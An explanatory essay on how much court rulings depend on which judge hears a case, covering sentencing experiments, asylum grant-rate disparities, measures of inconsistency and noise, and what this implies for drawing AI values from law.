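# Differences Between Judges and Irrelevant Influences on Legal Rulings

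## Why the choice of judge can matter, and why it matters for AI

Inter-judge disparity is a difference in outcomes between judges who hear comparable cases. Researchers have documented it in American criminal courts since at least 1919, and they later documented it in disability-benefit and immigration cases. Other, more disputed studies report that rulings also shift with extraneous influences, which are factors that no legal rule makes relevant, such as a meal break or the weather.

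Suppose a Colombian woman applies for asylum at the immigration court in Miami, saying that an armed group threatened to kill her over her political work. To qualify, she needs a well-founded fear of persecution on one of a few listed grounds, which include political opinion. A clerk assigns her file at random, and it could go to either of two judges in the same building. Her chances might depend on which judge gets it, even though her evidence and the statute would be the same. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag compared immigration judges' records and found that one Miami judge had granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. They quote Robert Jackson, who as US Attorney General told Congress in 1940 that it offends one's sense of justice when a judgment depends largely on the personality of the judge, "a purely fortuitous circumstance".

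### Where the law leaves room for the judge

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives a deliberately simple account of how a judge decides a new case. The judge works out which legal issues the case raises, looks for rules in statutes and constitutions, and then reads the precedents, the earlier decisions that courts treat as examples or rules for later ones. She extrapolates from the pattern in those decisions to the new case. Sometimes more than one extrapolation fits the precedents equally well, and she must choose between them on grounds such as justice, equity or policy. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described courts in this position as striking a balance between competing interests.

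That picture starts from known facts, but a trial judge often has to find the facts first. The Colombian woman probably has no document that proves the threat, so the judge must decide whether to believe her. If she gets a date wrong, one judge may think she is lying, while another may see the mistake as an ordinary effect of fear. The two judges could interpret the statute the same way and still reach opposite rulings.

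Vague legal standards also leave room for judges to disagree. A judge who fully believes an asylum applicant's story must still decide whether her fear is "well-founded", which means deciding how probable and how grave the danger has to be. The standard of "reasonable" care in negligence law is similarly vague. Appeal courts reduce the room for disagreement by setting precedents, but new cases keep arising with facts that no precedent quite covers.

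Judges also choose the sentence or remedy. A criminal statute commonly sets a maximum and lets the judge pick a term below it, so two judges who agree on the facts and the law can still give sentences that differ by years. In a civil case, a court that finds for the plaintiff may have several forms of relief to choose from.

### The formalist and realist pictures

American lawyers usually describe the history of this subject as a quarrel between formalists and realists. In this account, which Tamanaha (2010) lays out and disputes in *Balanced Realism on Judging*, the formalists of the 1870s to the 1920s saw law as a complete and logically ordered system from which a judge could deduce the one correct answer to each case. The legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s replied that the law is full of gaps and contradictions, and that judges decide by preference and build the legal argument afterwards.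 People often summarize the realist position, usually to mock it, by saying that justice is what the judge ate for breakfast. Priel (2020), in *Law Is What the Judge Had for Breakfast*, found the idea in the writings of the realists Karl Llewellyn and Jerome Frank, and in legal and non-legal sources from long before them. Priel argues that it may once have been a fairly serious claim, because for much of the nineteenth century people widely believed that health depended on digestion. Researchers have since tested a similar claim by comparing parole decisions before and after judges' meal breaks.

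Hardly anyone seems to have held the formalist view in its pure form. Writing for the Institute for Advanced Study, Tamanaha says he searched a legal database for "judicial legislation" before 1900 and found nearly four hundred documents. He had expected very few, since formalists supposedly denied that judges make law. One was an 1881 speech by William Hammond, a law school dean whom historians have counted among the contributors to formalism. Hammond thought it useless for judges to cite twenty cases for a ruling when everyone knew that another twenty would support the opposite ruling.

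The legal philosopher Brian Leiter disputes much of what Tamanaha says about the realists, but Leiter (2010) grants that Tamanaha has at least a prima facie case against anyone who thinks crude formalism was prevalent in the nineteenth century. Leiter's own reading of the realists, in *Toward a Naturalized Jurisprudence*, is much milder than the breakfast saying. In his account, the realists all claimed that judges respond primarily to the facts of the case. If judges all responded to the facts in the same way, they would be quite predictable, no matter how loosely the written rules bound them.

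Theorists still disagree about how much the law settles, as Fischman describes in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*. Rule sceptics think legal rules seldom dictate a result. Hart thought they do in most cases but leave some open. Ronald Dworkin held that the law always contains a right answer, though judges do not always give it. Fischman adds that nobody has taken seriously the idea that judging is perfectly objective and predictable. A study that only shows that some disparity exists therefore refutes a view nobody defends, so it is more useful to measure how large the disparity is.

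### Random assignment

A raw comparison of two judges' records proves little, because their cases may differ. A judge who grants a fifth of asylum claims may be strict, or may sit in a court where most applicants have no lawyer and little evidence. Random assignment deals with this problem. When a clerk or a computer assigns cases by chance among the judges of one court over one period, the judges' caseloads are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, such as how convincing the applicants are in person. If two judges' grant rates then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the judges and how they run their courtrooms.

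Random assignment makes judges' caseloads similar only on average, and only within one court over one period. If each judge hears ten cases, one could easily draw most of the strong claims, but this is very unlikely if each hears several hundred. Randomly assigning cases among Miami judges makes those judges comparable with each other, but not with judges in New York, whose applicants may come from other countries with other stories. The judges also must not influence which cases enter the data. Fischman gives the example of a study of published opinions, which is biased if the decision to publish depends on who the judge is.

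Even when cases are assigned to judges perfectly at random, only one judge rules on each case, so nobody observes what the other Miami judge would have done with the Colombian woman's claim. Fischman gives the example of two judges who would each find for the plaintiff in half of an identical set of cases. They might agree on every case, disagree on every case, or both be flipping coins. Their rates are equal in all three situations, so a researcher who sees only the rates cannot tell which one is true.

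### Inconsistency, indeterminacy and error

Fischman separates three quantities that people tend to conflate when they discuss judging. *Inconsistency* is the probability that two judges picked at random would decide the same case differently. For example, two Miami judges are inconsistent on the Colombian woman's claim if one would grant it and the other would refuse it. *Indeterminacy* is the share of cases in which the law does not require one particular result, as when the evidence of danger is so evenly balanced that a judge could lawfully grant or refuse the claim. *Error* is the share of cases in which the ruling conflicts with the result the law requires, for example because the judge overlooked a statute that plainly covered the applicant.

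When two judges disagree about whether to grant a claim, either the law left the matter open or one of them is wrong, and the disagreement alone does not show which. Judges who agree can also both be wrong. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly and in the same way, so its inconsistency is zero. If a third judge joins who decides every case correctly, inconsistency rises and error falls. A reformer who measured only disagreement would conclude that the court had got worse.

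Fischman mostly has in mind errors about who wins. A court can also pick the right winner and the wrong remedy, or reach the right result for a bad reason, and a count of wins and losses won't show either problem.

Inconsistency is the easiest of these quantities to define without controversy, because its definition refers only to what judges decide. Measuring a court's error or indeterminacy depends on a view about what the law requires, which legal philosophers dispute.

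There are still reasons to care about inconsistency for its own sake. People can plan around a rule if they know how courts will apply it, whichever judge they get. The Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis thought that settling a rule could matter more than settling it correctly. It also seems unjust for one defendant to serve longer than an equally culpable one because they were assigned different judges. Some legal theorists argue that the gap between the two sentences is not unjust in itself and is only a sign that at least one sentence did not follow the law.

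### Bias and noise

A second vocabulary comes from psychology. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, apply it to doctors, food inspectors and insurers as well as judges. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same, such as when two judges in one courthouse give different sentences to people who committed the same crime. Bias is a shared tendency in one direction. If every judge in a court distrusts applicants who testify through an interpreter, the court is biased, and reassigning a case to another of its judges will not remove the bias. Sibony and Sunstein, summarising *Noise*, compare bias to shots that cluster away from the bullseye and noise to shots that scatter all over the target. They call both "error", using the word more broadly than Fischman does, since variation in sentences can be unwanted even where the law permits each sentence.

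Noise has several sources. *Level noise* arises because some judges are harsher on average than others. *Using Algorithms in Governance* (Sunstein, 2023) gives the example of Judge Smith, who is strict about granting asylum, and Judge Jones, who is lenient. *Pattern noise* arises because judges rank or weigh the same cases differently. For example, Judge Williams is reluctant to give disability benefits to people with depression or anxiety but readily gives them to people with chronic pain, while Judge Johnson does the opposite. *Occasion noise* is variation in how one judge would rule on the same case at different times. For example, a tired judge may refuse a claim that the same judge would have granted after a good night's sleep.

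Pattern noise is the hardest of these to see in court records. Williams and Johnson might approve the same share of claims but disagree about most of them, like Fischman's two fifty-fifty judges. A researcher who compared their approval rates would find no level noise and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter which of them hears a claim. Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise is in many cases the largest source of noise. If that is true of courts, gaps between judges' average rates understate how much it matters which judge is assigned.

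Fischman's definition of inconsistency assumes, for simplicity, that a judge would decide the same case the same way twice. If mood or fatigue can change a ruling, an effect called occasion noise, then a judge can be inconsistent with herself, and some of the apparent difference between two judges may come from their mood or fatigue when they ruled.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman also says in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that noise is a statistical phenomenon, which nobody can identify in any particular judgment. If the strict judge refuses the Colombian woman's claim, the lenient judge might have refused it too. So although the two judges' grant rates show that it matters which judge is assigned in that court, they don't show that this decided her case.

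Calling variation "unwanted", as the definition of noise does, is also a value judgment. Sibony and Sunstein acknowledge that pattern noise reflects the values and tastes of individual judges, and people often prize that individuality elsewhere. Someone who thinks the law deliberately leaves certain choices to a judge's conscience may not want to remove all the resulting variation.

### Law as a source of values for AI

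AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. So far, the companies that build the systems have mostly chosen which values, in documents they write themselves. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, want developers to draw on law as well, because democratic institutions make it in public and through procedures that people accept as legitimate. O'Keefe et al. (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents should rigorously obey the law, and note that OpenAI and Anthropic had already included references to legality in their models' guidelines. But "the law" can mean either the texts and doctrines or the body of actual rulings. If the ruling on one set of facts depends on which judge happens to get the case, a developer who trains a model on rulings also trains it on those chance differences. A developer who relies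 on the texts instead still needs a way to settle the questions on which judges disagree. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) contains an objection to treating law as a stable proxy for a society's values, though on the different ground that legal regimes can conflict with one another. Kolt and colleagues list the "ambiguous, inconsistent, and contested nature of law" among their open questions, but point out that every set of rules in ordinary language has the same problem. How much weight the worry deserves depends largely on how often judges would decide the same case differently, and why.

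## Giving many judges the same simulated case

Since only one judge rules on each real case, some researchers write up a case and send the same file to many judges. Because the facts are identical, any difference between the rulings comes from the judges themselves. But nobody goes to prison or wins damages as a result of these rulings, and judges might behave differently when somebody does.

### Fifty judges sentence the same offenders

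*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes an experiment that the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ran on themselves that year. Over six weeks, 50 judges each read about thirty presentence reports, the files that probation officers prepare on a convicted person's crime, record and circumstances, and wrote down a sentence for each offender. The first twenty reports came from real cases in the circuit, with names and places changed. The researchers had asked for reports that would not strike a judge as unusual.

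Three of the cases give an idea of the spread:

| Case | Mildest sentence | Median sentence | Harshest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate lending and tax offences, by a union official with three earlier convictions | 3 years in prison | 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine | 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine |
| Bank robbery, by a man in his early twenties who pleaded guilty | 5 years in prison | 10 years in prison | 18 years in prison and a $5,000 fine |
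| Theft from an interstate shipment, by a man with no earlier record | 4 years' probation | 3 years in prison | 7½ years in prison |

One or two eccentric judges can't explain these ranges. Seven judges gave the bank robber five years, and twelve gave him fifteen or more. The judges agreed somewhat more about the thief, and 13 of the 45 ranked in his case gave him exactly three years. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. In 12 of those cases, they disagreed even if one ignores the five harshest and five mildest sentences.

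Parole would have narrowed some of these gaps. The extortionist's sentence ranged from three to twenty years depending on the judge, but he would have become eligible for release after one year at the low end and six years and eight months at the high end. Parole could not have reduced the difference between going to prison and staying out of it.

Long service on the bench did not seem to reduce disagreement. Partridge and Eldridge separated the 32 judges who had joined by August 1968 from the 18 who had joined since July 1971, and found that the longer-serving judges also disagreed a great deal. Judges in the Eastern District of New York were probably a little harsher than the rest, but an offender's sentence depended much more on which judge within a district heard the case.

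Few of these judges were consistently harsh or consistently lenient, which is the pattern level noise would produce. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the sentences in thirteen of the cases from harshest to mildest and averaged each judge's ranks. A judge who was always in the exact middle would have an average rank of 25.5. Twenty-nine judges had averages within three places of that, but 26 of them gave one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten mildest in at least one other. One judge, whose average was 27, gave the mildest sentence in one case and the second harshest in another. Only two judges were consistently severe and one consistently lenient, so removing those three would have made little difference to the disparity.

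This looks like a lot of pattern noise and not much level noise, meaning that the judges differed mostly over which offenders deserved severity. Partridge and Eldridge thought that each judge might well have had a rational and consistent explanation for his sentences, but a different one from his colleagues. Ranks probably exaggerate the effect, though, because when many sentences are close together, a few months can move a judge a long way up or down the list. No judge sentenced the same file twice, so some of the movement may also be occasion noise.

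### Splitting the disagreement into parts

With a later survey, the disagreement can be measured in years instead of ranks. For *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) sent interviewers to 264 federal trial judges around the country in late 1979, and based their main analysis on 208 of them. Each judge sentenced sixteen invented offenders, each described by seven facts on cards. Half were bank robbers and half were fraudsters. The other facts each took one of two extreme values. For example, an offender had either no arrests or twelve arrests and four convictions, and had taken either less than $1,000 or more than $100,000. The judges had to say how long each offender should actually serve, which removes the effect of parole.

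The average prison term was seven years. Clancy and colleagues divided up the variance in prison terms, a measure of how widely they were spread. Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance, and differences in the judges' average severity, called level noise, accounted for 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

Clancy and colleagues' figures imply that the 34% comes entirely from judges disagreeing about particular cases, which is pattern noise plus any occasion noise. The 45% has 15 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of cases, so it already includes every difference between the sixteen cases' average sentences. That covers facts that matter more in combination, such as a guilty plea that helps an accomplice but not a ringleader. Clancy and colleagues nevertheless attribute some of the 34% to such combinations,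 and most of it to judges who react differently to the same fact.

On this reading, disagreement between judges made up more than half of the variance, and level noise (differences in the judges' overall severity) made up less than half of that disagreement. The same figures imply a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of about 2.5 years for level noise and about 3.5 years for the rest of the disagreement.

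At least part of the 34% seems to reflect settled differences in outlook and not just the judge's mood that day. If it were all random scatter, the interaction between the judge and each two-valued fact on the cards would account for only about 2% of the total variance. The interaction with the type of crime accounted for 11.7%, because judges differed a good deal over how much worse robbery was than fraud, and the interaction with the offender's record accounted for 4.8%. The interactions with the offender's age, role and plea and with the amount of money were all about as large as chance would produce, or smaller.

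Because averages hide pattern noise, Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, two of whom worked for the US Sentencing Commission, treat the gaps between judges' averages as a small part of a disparity that simulations show more fully. But those gaps can also account for much of the variation. Clancy and colleagues attributed 55% of the variance in supervised time, as opposed to prison time, to differences in how much of it judges gave overall, and just 1% to differences between cases.

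The judges may have disagreed partly because they wanted different things from a sentence. The interviewers asked each judge to name the main goal of the sentence in four of the cases, and a majority agreed on a goal in only three of the sixteen. In about half of the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender from committing more crimes gave the longest terms, and those who hoped to rehabilitate him tended to give the shortest. The judges named the goal after choosing the sentence, so it might have been a rationalisation. Southern judges and judges who called themselves conservative also gave longer terms on average. Surveys like these later helped make the case for federal sentencing guidelines.

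### Changing one detail of a case

Researchers can also test for extraneous influences by sending out two versions of a case that differ in a single detail.

Some of the best-known experiments of this kind are about anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, had German legal professionals set the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case by rolling dice that were loaded to come up as either three or nine. Participants who rolled nine gave sentences of about eight months on average, and those who rolled three gave about five. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, asked American federal magistrate judges how much they would award in a serious injury claim. Some of the judges first had to rule on a motion on the ground that the claim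 was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion was plainly hopeless and nearly all rejected it, but they then awarded almost 30% less than judges who had not seen it.

Partridge and Eldridge had tried something similar without finding an effect. In one case, half of their judges read a probation officer's recommendation of three years in prison and the other half read no recommendation, and the two groups' sentences did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence against the anchoring experiments, because three years was also the median sentence among judges who saw no recommendation, so anchoring on three years would not have moved the median. And with so few judges, the statistical test could only detect a difference of around 40 percentage points or more.

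In court, a prosecutor's demand usually carries some information about how serious the crime is, so a judge has good reason to consider it. A demand set by dice carries no such information, so the result is evidence against the view that judges respond only to the information in a demand. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of a real demand's influence is anchoring.

### The general and the precedent

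Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, compared the influence of a legal consideration with that of an irrelevant one. They gave US federal judges 50 minutes to decide an appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. (Their working paper counts 32 judges, and later papers count 31.) A trial court had sentenced a general to 27 years for aiding war crimes, because he had supplied an armed group in Bosnia that he knew was attacking civilians. According to the article's *Online Appendix*, the two sides agreed on the facts, and agreed that the judges had to acquit him if the law required a helper to direct his help specifically at the crimes. The judges only had to decide whether the law required that.

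The experiment used a 2 × 2 design that paired each of two precedents with each of two defendants, both generals. One precedent seemed to require specific direction, which favoured the defendant, and the other rejected that requirement. One general was a Serb who later chaired a party called United Serbia. The other was a Croat who joined a reconciliation commission and expressed deep regret for the bloodshed. Regret might justify a shorter sentence, but it does not affect the legal definition of aiding a crime.

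The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' rulings, but they upheld one general's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned what kind of man the general was. This is a reason to be cautious about reading judges' opinions as a record of what influenced their decisions.

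With about fifteen judges per general, a gap of 45 percentage points is about seven votes. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than one time in a hundred, but the experiment could easily have missed the effect of a precedent that swayed only two or three judges. The two generals also differed in nationality, politics and remorse, so the experiment can't show which of these the judges responded to.

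The experimenters chose a weak precedent on purpose, and each side's brief explained how to get around the unfavourable decision. A judge who was not swayed by the precedent wasn't necessarily making a legal mistake. In Fischman's terms, the case may have been indeterminate, so that the judges' sympathies decided a question the law had left open.

The precedent was strong enough to influence other participants, however. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making* (2024), 91 students from elite American law schools did the same exercise, and their decisions depended on the precedent and not on the defendant. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, later found the same pattern in a language model. A larger study, described by Spamann (2021) in *Judges in the Lab*, also makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke of a small sample. Researchers gave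 a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries, some of whom saw a precedent that strongly favoured the defendant, and again reported no precedent effect.

### The car accident

The judges in the war-crimes experiment worked with foreign law they had probably never seen. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, used a much more ordinary dispute. They asked 61 federal judges to decide a claim arising from a car accident that happened in one state when both parties lived in another. The states were Kansas and Nebraska, and the choice between their laws determined whether damages were capped.

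In half of the versions the case was in Wyoming, whose courts follow a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident governs, so that law was the correct answer. In the other half it was in South Dakota, whose courts use a flexible standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties lived. About 77% of the judges reached the expected result under the rule, and fewer than half did under the standard. Judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to go by the place of the accident instead, according to a summary by the experimenters that Lutzi (2023) posted on a conflict-of-laws blog.

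I think the word "correct" is fair for Wyoming, where the place of the accident alone decides which law applies. It is more doubtful for South Dakota, whose standard comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary of American law. Under that standard, courts weigh several connections, including the place of the injury and the parties' homes. For personal injuries, they start from the law of the place of injury and depart from it only if another state has a more significant relationship to the issue. Courts often prefer the law of the parties' shared home state on a question like a damages cap, but a judge who applied the accident state's law had a respectable argument. Some of what the experimenters counted as departures from the law may therefore be rulings on which the law had no clear answer.

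The departures from the Wyoming rule are harder to excuse, although they came from only about seven judges (23% of about thirty). In a working paper, Klerman and Spamann add that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Some may have disliked the cap or misapplied it. The judges did not favour whichever party the experimenters had made more sympathetic, whereas the judges in the experiment with the generals did.

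In their working paper, Klerman and Spamann reported weak evidence that the law mattered and stronger evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do. In the published abstract, they call the evidence on both points weak at best. This doesn't show that the law doesn't matter, because with 61 judges spread over eight versions, even a fairly large effect could be hard to detect.

### Would the same judges disagree in court?

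The standard objection to these experiments is that deciding a simulated case from a file is very different from deciding a real one in court. In court, judges hear advocates argue, may have to publish an opinion that a higher court will read, and decide what happens to a real defendant. Any of these differences might make judges more careful and their rulings more alike.

Partridge and Eldridge worried that judges might have been careless because the sentences had no consequences, and noted that a few had even returned unlawful ones. They reasoned that carelessness should matter least when a judge has handled many similar cases, so they looked at eight cases involving common offences, counting only judges with more than five years' service, and found about the same spread. They were not very worried that the judges never met the offenders, since a good or bad impression would probably shift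 everyone's sentences without narrowing the range. They also pointed out that the study could understate disparity, because all the judges read the same report from the same fictitious probation officer, while in real life different officers would describe similar offenders differently. On balance they thought the disparity they found was a reasonably good approximation of what happened in the circuit's courtrooms.

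I find this mostly persuasive for their study, which used full reports on real offenders, but less so for the later survey, where a judge had only seven facts and may have imagined the rest. Clancy and colleagues admit that more information might have reduced the disagreement. They compared their results with an analysis of real sentences and found that, for bank robbery, four factors had the same order of importance in both, with the offender's record first and the plea last. This suggests that, on average, judges weighed the simulated cases much as they weigh real ones, but it doesn't show that they disagree with each other as much in court.

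Sentencing councils offer a more direct comparison. In the Eastern District of New York, a judge had to consult two colleagues before passing sentence. Council members study the file and propose a sentence before they meet, so a researcher can compare their independent proposals for the same real offender. Shari Diamond and Hans Zeisel studied councils there and in Chicago, and Clancy and colleagues cite their work as evidence of serious disparity. So judges also disagree about real offenders. This only partly answers concerns about simulated cases, however, because only one council member passes the sentence. The other two give advice based on a file, which is much like taking part in an experiment.

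The councils apparently did not teach judges to give similar sentences on their own, either. All ten Eastern District judges in Partridge and Eldridge's experiment had at least two years' experience with the councils. When they sentenced alone, their sentences still ranged from five to fifteen years for both the extortionist and the bank robber.

*Bias in Choice of Law* (Klerman, 2023) compares the car-accident experiment with a database of real civil cases involving vehicle accidents. The experiment showed some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard, and Klerman found some evidence of it in the real cases too.

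Something close to this experiment has also happened in real courts. *Charting the Influences on the Judicial Mind* (Sisk, Heise and Morriss, 1998) describes how hundreds of federal trial judges had to decide in 1988 whether the new sentencing guidelines were constitutional. They had real defendants and advocates, and many wrote opinions, but they disagreed until the Supreme Court upheld the guidelines the following year. The absence of a real courtroom therefore can't fully explain why judges disagree in experiments. But this was a new constitutional question on which no higher court had yet given a binding answer, so judges would probably disagree more about it than about a routine case.

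## Asylum cases assigned by chance to different judges

US immigration judges decide real asylum claims, unlike the judges in those experiments, and a refusal can send someone back to a country where they may be jailed or killed. Their courts assign most cases by chance and receive thousands of claims from the same few countries, so researchers can compare judges with large, similar caseloads.

### The legal test and the stages of decision

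To win asylum, an applicant must show a well-founded fear of persecution in her own country. Her race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group must be at least one central reason for the persecution. A fear can be well-founded even when persecution is unlikely. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues note that a 10% chance may be enough under a 1987 Supreme Court decision. An applicant who doesn't qualify, for example because she applied more than a year after arriving and has no good excuse, can still ask for a lesser protection called withholding of removal. For that she must show that persecution is more likely than not. Withholding doesn't lead to permanent residence, and it doesn't cover her husband or children.

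Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expected experienced adjudicators to differ only a little on whether an applicant's story, if true, meets this test, and somewhat more on whether to believe the story.

An asylum officer of the Department of Homeland Security first interviews anyone who applies on their own initiative, with no opposing lawyer present. In the early 2000s these officers granted about 35% of the claims they decided and sent most of the others to immigration court. There a judge hears the claim afresh, and a government lawyer usually argues against it. People whom the authorities arrest before they apply can raise asylum only in court, as a defence against deportation. Applicants may bring a lawyer, but the government doesn't provide one. An applicant who loses can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to a federal appeals court. The appeals court must accept the findings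 of fact unless the evidence would compel any reasonable adjudicator to disagree. If it rules for the applicant, it can normally only send the case back to the Board.

Immigration judges and Board members work for the Justice Department. Until 1983, the judges belonged to the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which also enforced immigration law and employed the lawyers who argued against asylum. They now belong to a separate agency within the department, the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR). They do not have the job security of ordinary federal judges, whom a president cannot fire. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*, President Trump has removed immigration judges with high grant rates.

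### Gaps within a single court

For *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues analysed immigration judges' decisions from January 2000 to August 2004. To compare judges on claims with a reasonable chance of success, they picked fifteen countries that each produced at least 500 claims in a year and had a grant rate of at least 30% before either asylum officers or judges. This left 78,459 decisions in the busier courts. They also removed detained applicants as far as they could, because particular judges tend to hear those cases.

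They then compared judges in the same court on applicants of the same nationality, counting only judges who had decided at least 50 such claims:

| Court and applicants | Lowest grant rate | Court average | Highest grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 52% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 30% | 88% |

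The two Los Angeles judges at the extremes had each decided more than 110 Chinese claims, so chance differences in the cases they were assigned can't plausibly explain a gap of 72 percentage points. The two New York judges worked in the same suite of offices.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues counted a judge as an outlier if her grant rate was more than 50% above or below the court's average. By this measure, half of the Miami judges were outliers on Colombian claims, but only 14% of the New York judges were outliers on Albanian ones. The grant rates themselves are better evidence than these shares, which are hard to compare because the cutoffs depend on each court's average. In Miami, the average was 30%, so judges were outliers if they granted less than 15% or more than 45% of claims. In New York, the average was 67%, so judges were outliers if they granted less than about 34%, but no judge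 could be an outlier for leniency because 50% above the average is more than 100%.

The same measure is more informative about two of the eight regional offices where asylum officers work, because their averages were close. In one office, the average was 35% and 6% of officers were outliers, while in another the average was 38% and 35% were outliers. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that training and supervision could explain why the best offices were consistent. But every new officer in the country took the same basic course, and a supervisor reviewed every decision in all eight offices, so either the offices applied these controls differently or their applicants differed.

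The gaps between courts were also large. Chinese applicants won 7% of the time in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando. These gaps are weaker evidence of differences between judges, because applicants go to the court that covers their home. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues knew of no reason why Orlando should attract so many more genuine refugees, but they couldn't rule one out.

### Lawyers, gender and earlier careers

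Legal representation had the strongest association with the result. Applicants with a lawyer won 45.6% of the time, and those without one won 16.3%. Some of this gap probably arises because lawyers turn down hopeless cases. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues doubt that selection explains all of it. They point out that clients of Georgetown University's student clinic won 89% of their cases, even though the clinic often took difficult ones. Two of these researchers chose the clinic's cases, however, and the clinic rejected frivolous claims. Its students could also spend much more time on a case than most lawyers can. The clinic's success rate therefore doesn't show how much an average lawyer would help an average applicant.

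Female judges granted 53.8% of claims and male judges 37.3%. The association remained in regressions that controlled for the other recorded variables. But gender may not be the cause, because the women may have differed from the men in ways the data didn't record. The raw percentages also pool all the courts, so they partly reflect which courts the women sat in. Among asylum officers, men granted a slightly higher share of claims than women, 44% compared with 41%.

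Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also found that an applicant's chances depended strongly on the judge's work before appointment. They recorded whether each judge had worked for the immigration agencies, elsewhere in government, in the military, for a non-governmental organisation, in private practice or in a university. People who are sceptical of asylum claims may be more likely to take certain jobs, so again this doesn't show that the earlier job changed the judge.

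### How often New York's judges would have disagreed

Fischman estimated how often judges would disagree about the same claim. He used 2,593 claims by Chinese applicants that the New York court decided in 2003, all of which had started with an asylum officer. Limiting the data to one court, one year and one nationality made the judges' caseloads about as similar as court records allow.

He also counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as losses, which many researchers leave out. Applicants were more likely to give up if they were assigned a judge who rarely granted asylum. If he had dropped those claims, he would have compared all of a lenient judge's applicants with only the more determined applicants of a strict judge.

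Among the 27 judges who decided at least 50 of these claims, grant rates ranged from 2% to 89%. The other judges were spread fairly evenly between those figures, so a few extreme judges can't explain the disparity. Fischman estimated that two judges picked at random would disagree on between 28.8% and 51.7% of the claims. The lower figure is correct if all the judges would rank the claims in the same order, from weakest to strongest, and differ only in how strong a claim must be for them to grant it. In that case, all the disagreement would be level noise. Any pattern noise would make the true figure higher.

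Fischman then asked how much error these rates imply. At least 20% of the rulings were wrong if every claim had one right answer, and at least 10% were wrong if the law allowed either result in a fifth of the claims. The judges could all have been free of error only if the law allowed either result in at least 84% of the claims, because it would have to permit the results of both the strictest judge and the most lenient one.

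So anyone who thinks the law settled most of these claims has to accept that the court made many mistakes. The true error rate could be much higher than these minimum figures. For example, if the most lenient judges were applying the law correctly, most of their colleagues were wrongly refusing refugees. However, this analysis also counts a claim as "open" if the evidence doesn't settle whether the applicant is telling the truth. There may be many such claims, since people who flee persecution often leave without documents. A high rate of open claims is therefore less strange here than in a court that mostly interprets statutes.

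### Newer figures and other explanations

The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a nonpartisan research organisation, obtains the courts' records and publishes figures for each judge. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) reports that the widest gap in the six fiscal years to September 2024 was in San Francisco, where one judge denied 1.3% of claims and another denied 91.6%. The gap in New York was nearly as wide, from 3.2% to 92.6%. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that the gap in San Francisco was still over 90 points in the period to August 2025, with grant rates from 4.8% to 97.1%.

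Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest grant rates among San Francisco's 50 judges in the 2024 figures. TRAC leaves out judges with fewer than 100 decisions. If 50 judges each decided 100 claims with the same underlying grant rate of 50%, the highest and lowest rates would typically be a little over 20 points apart. This is far less than 90 points, but it means that a gap of ten points or so in a small court may be due to chance alone.

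Timing is a more serious problem for these figures, because both the applicants and the rules changed over the six years. A judge who retired in 2020 and one who started in 2023 could have different rates even if they would have decided every claim the same way. Timing probably explains some of San Francisco's 90-point gap, but it can't explain the similar gap Fischman found in New York within a single year.

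TRAC's grant rates for judges also include relief other than asylum. One judge's report, for the period to June 2026, gives a grant rate of 24.2%, which combines 5 grants of asylum and 87 grants of other relief among 380 claims. He granted asylum itself in 1.3% of cases.

Courts may give one judge all the juveniles or all the detained applicants, so assignment is not always random. A judge's denial rate can change sharply after a move to a court with different kinds of cases. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, which covers fiscal years 2016 to 2021, describes a judge who denied 27% of claims in New York's main court and 82% after moving to a court for detained people in the same city. Another judge's denial rate rose from about 14% in San Francisco to nearly 95% in Cleveland. Unless these judges' views on asylum changed, their cases in the two courts must have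 been very different.

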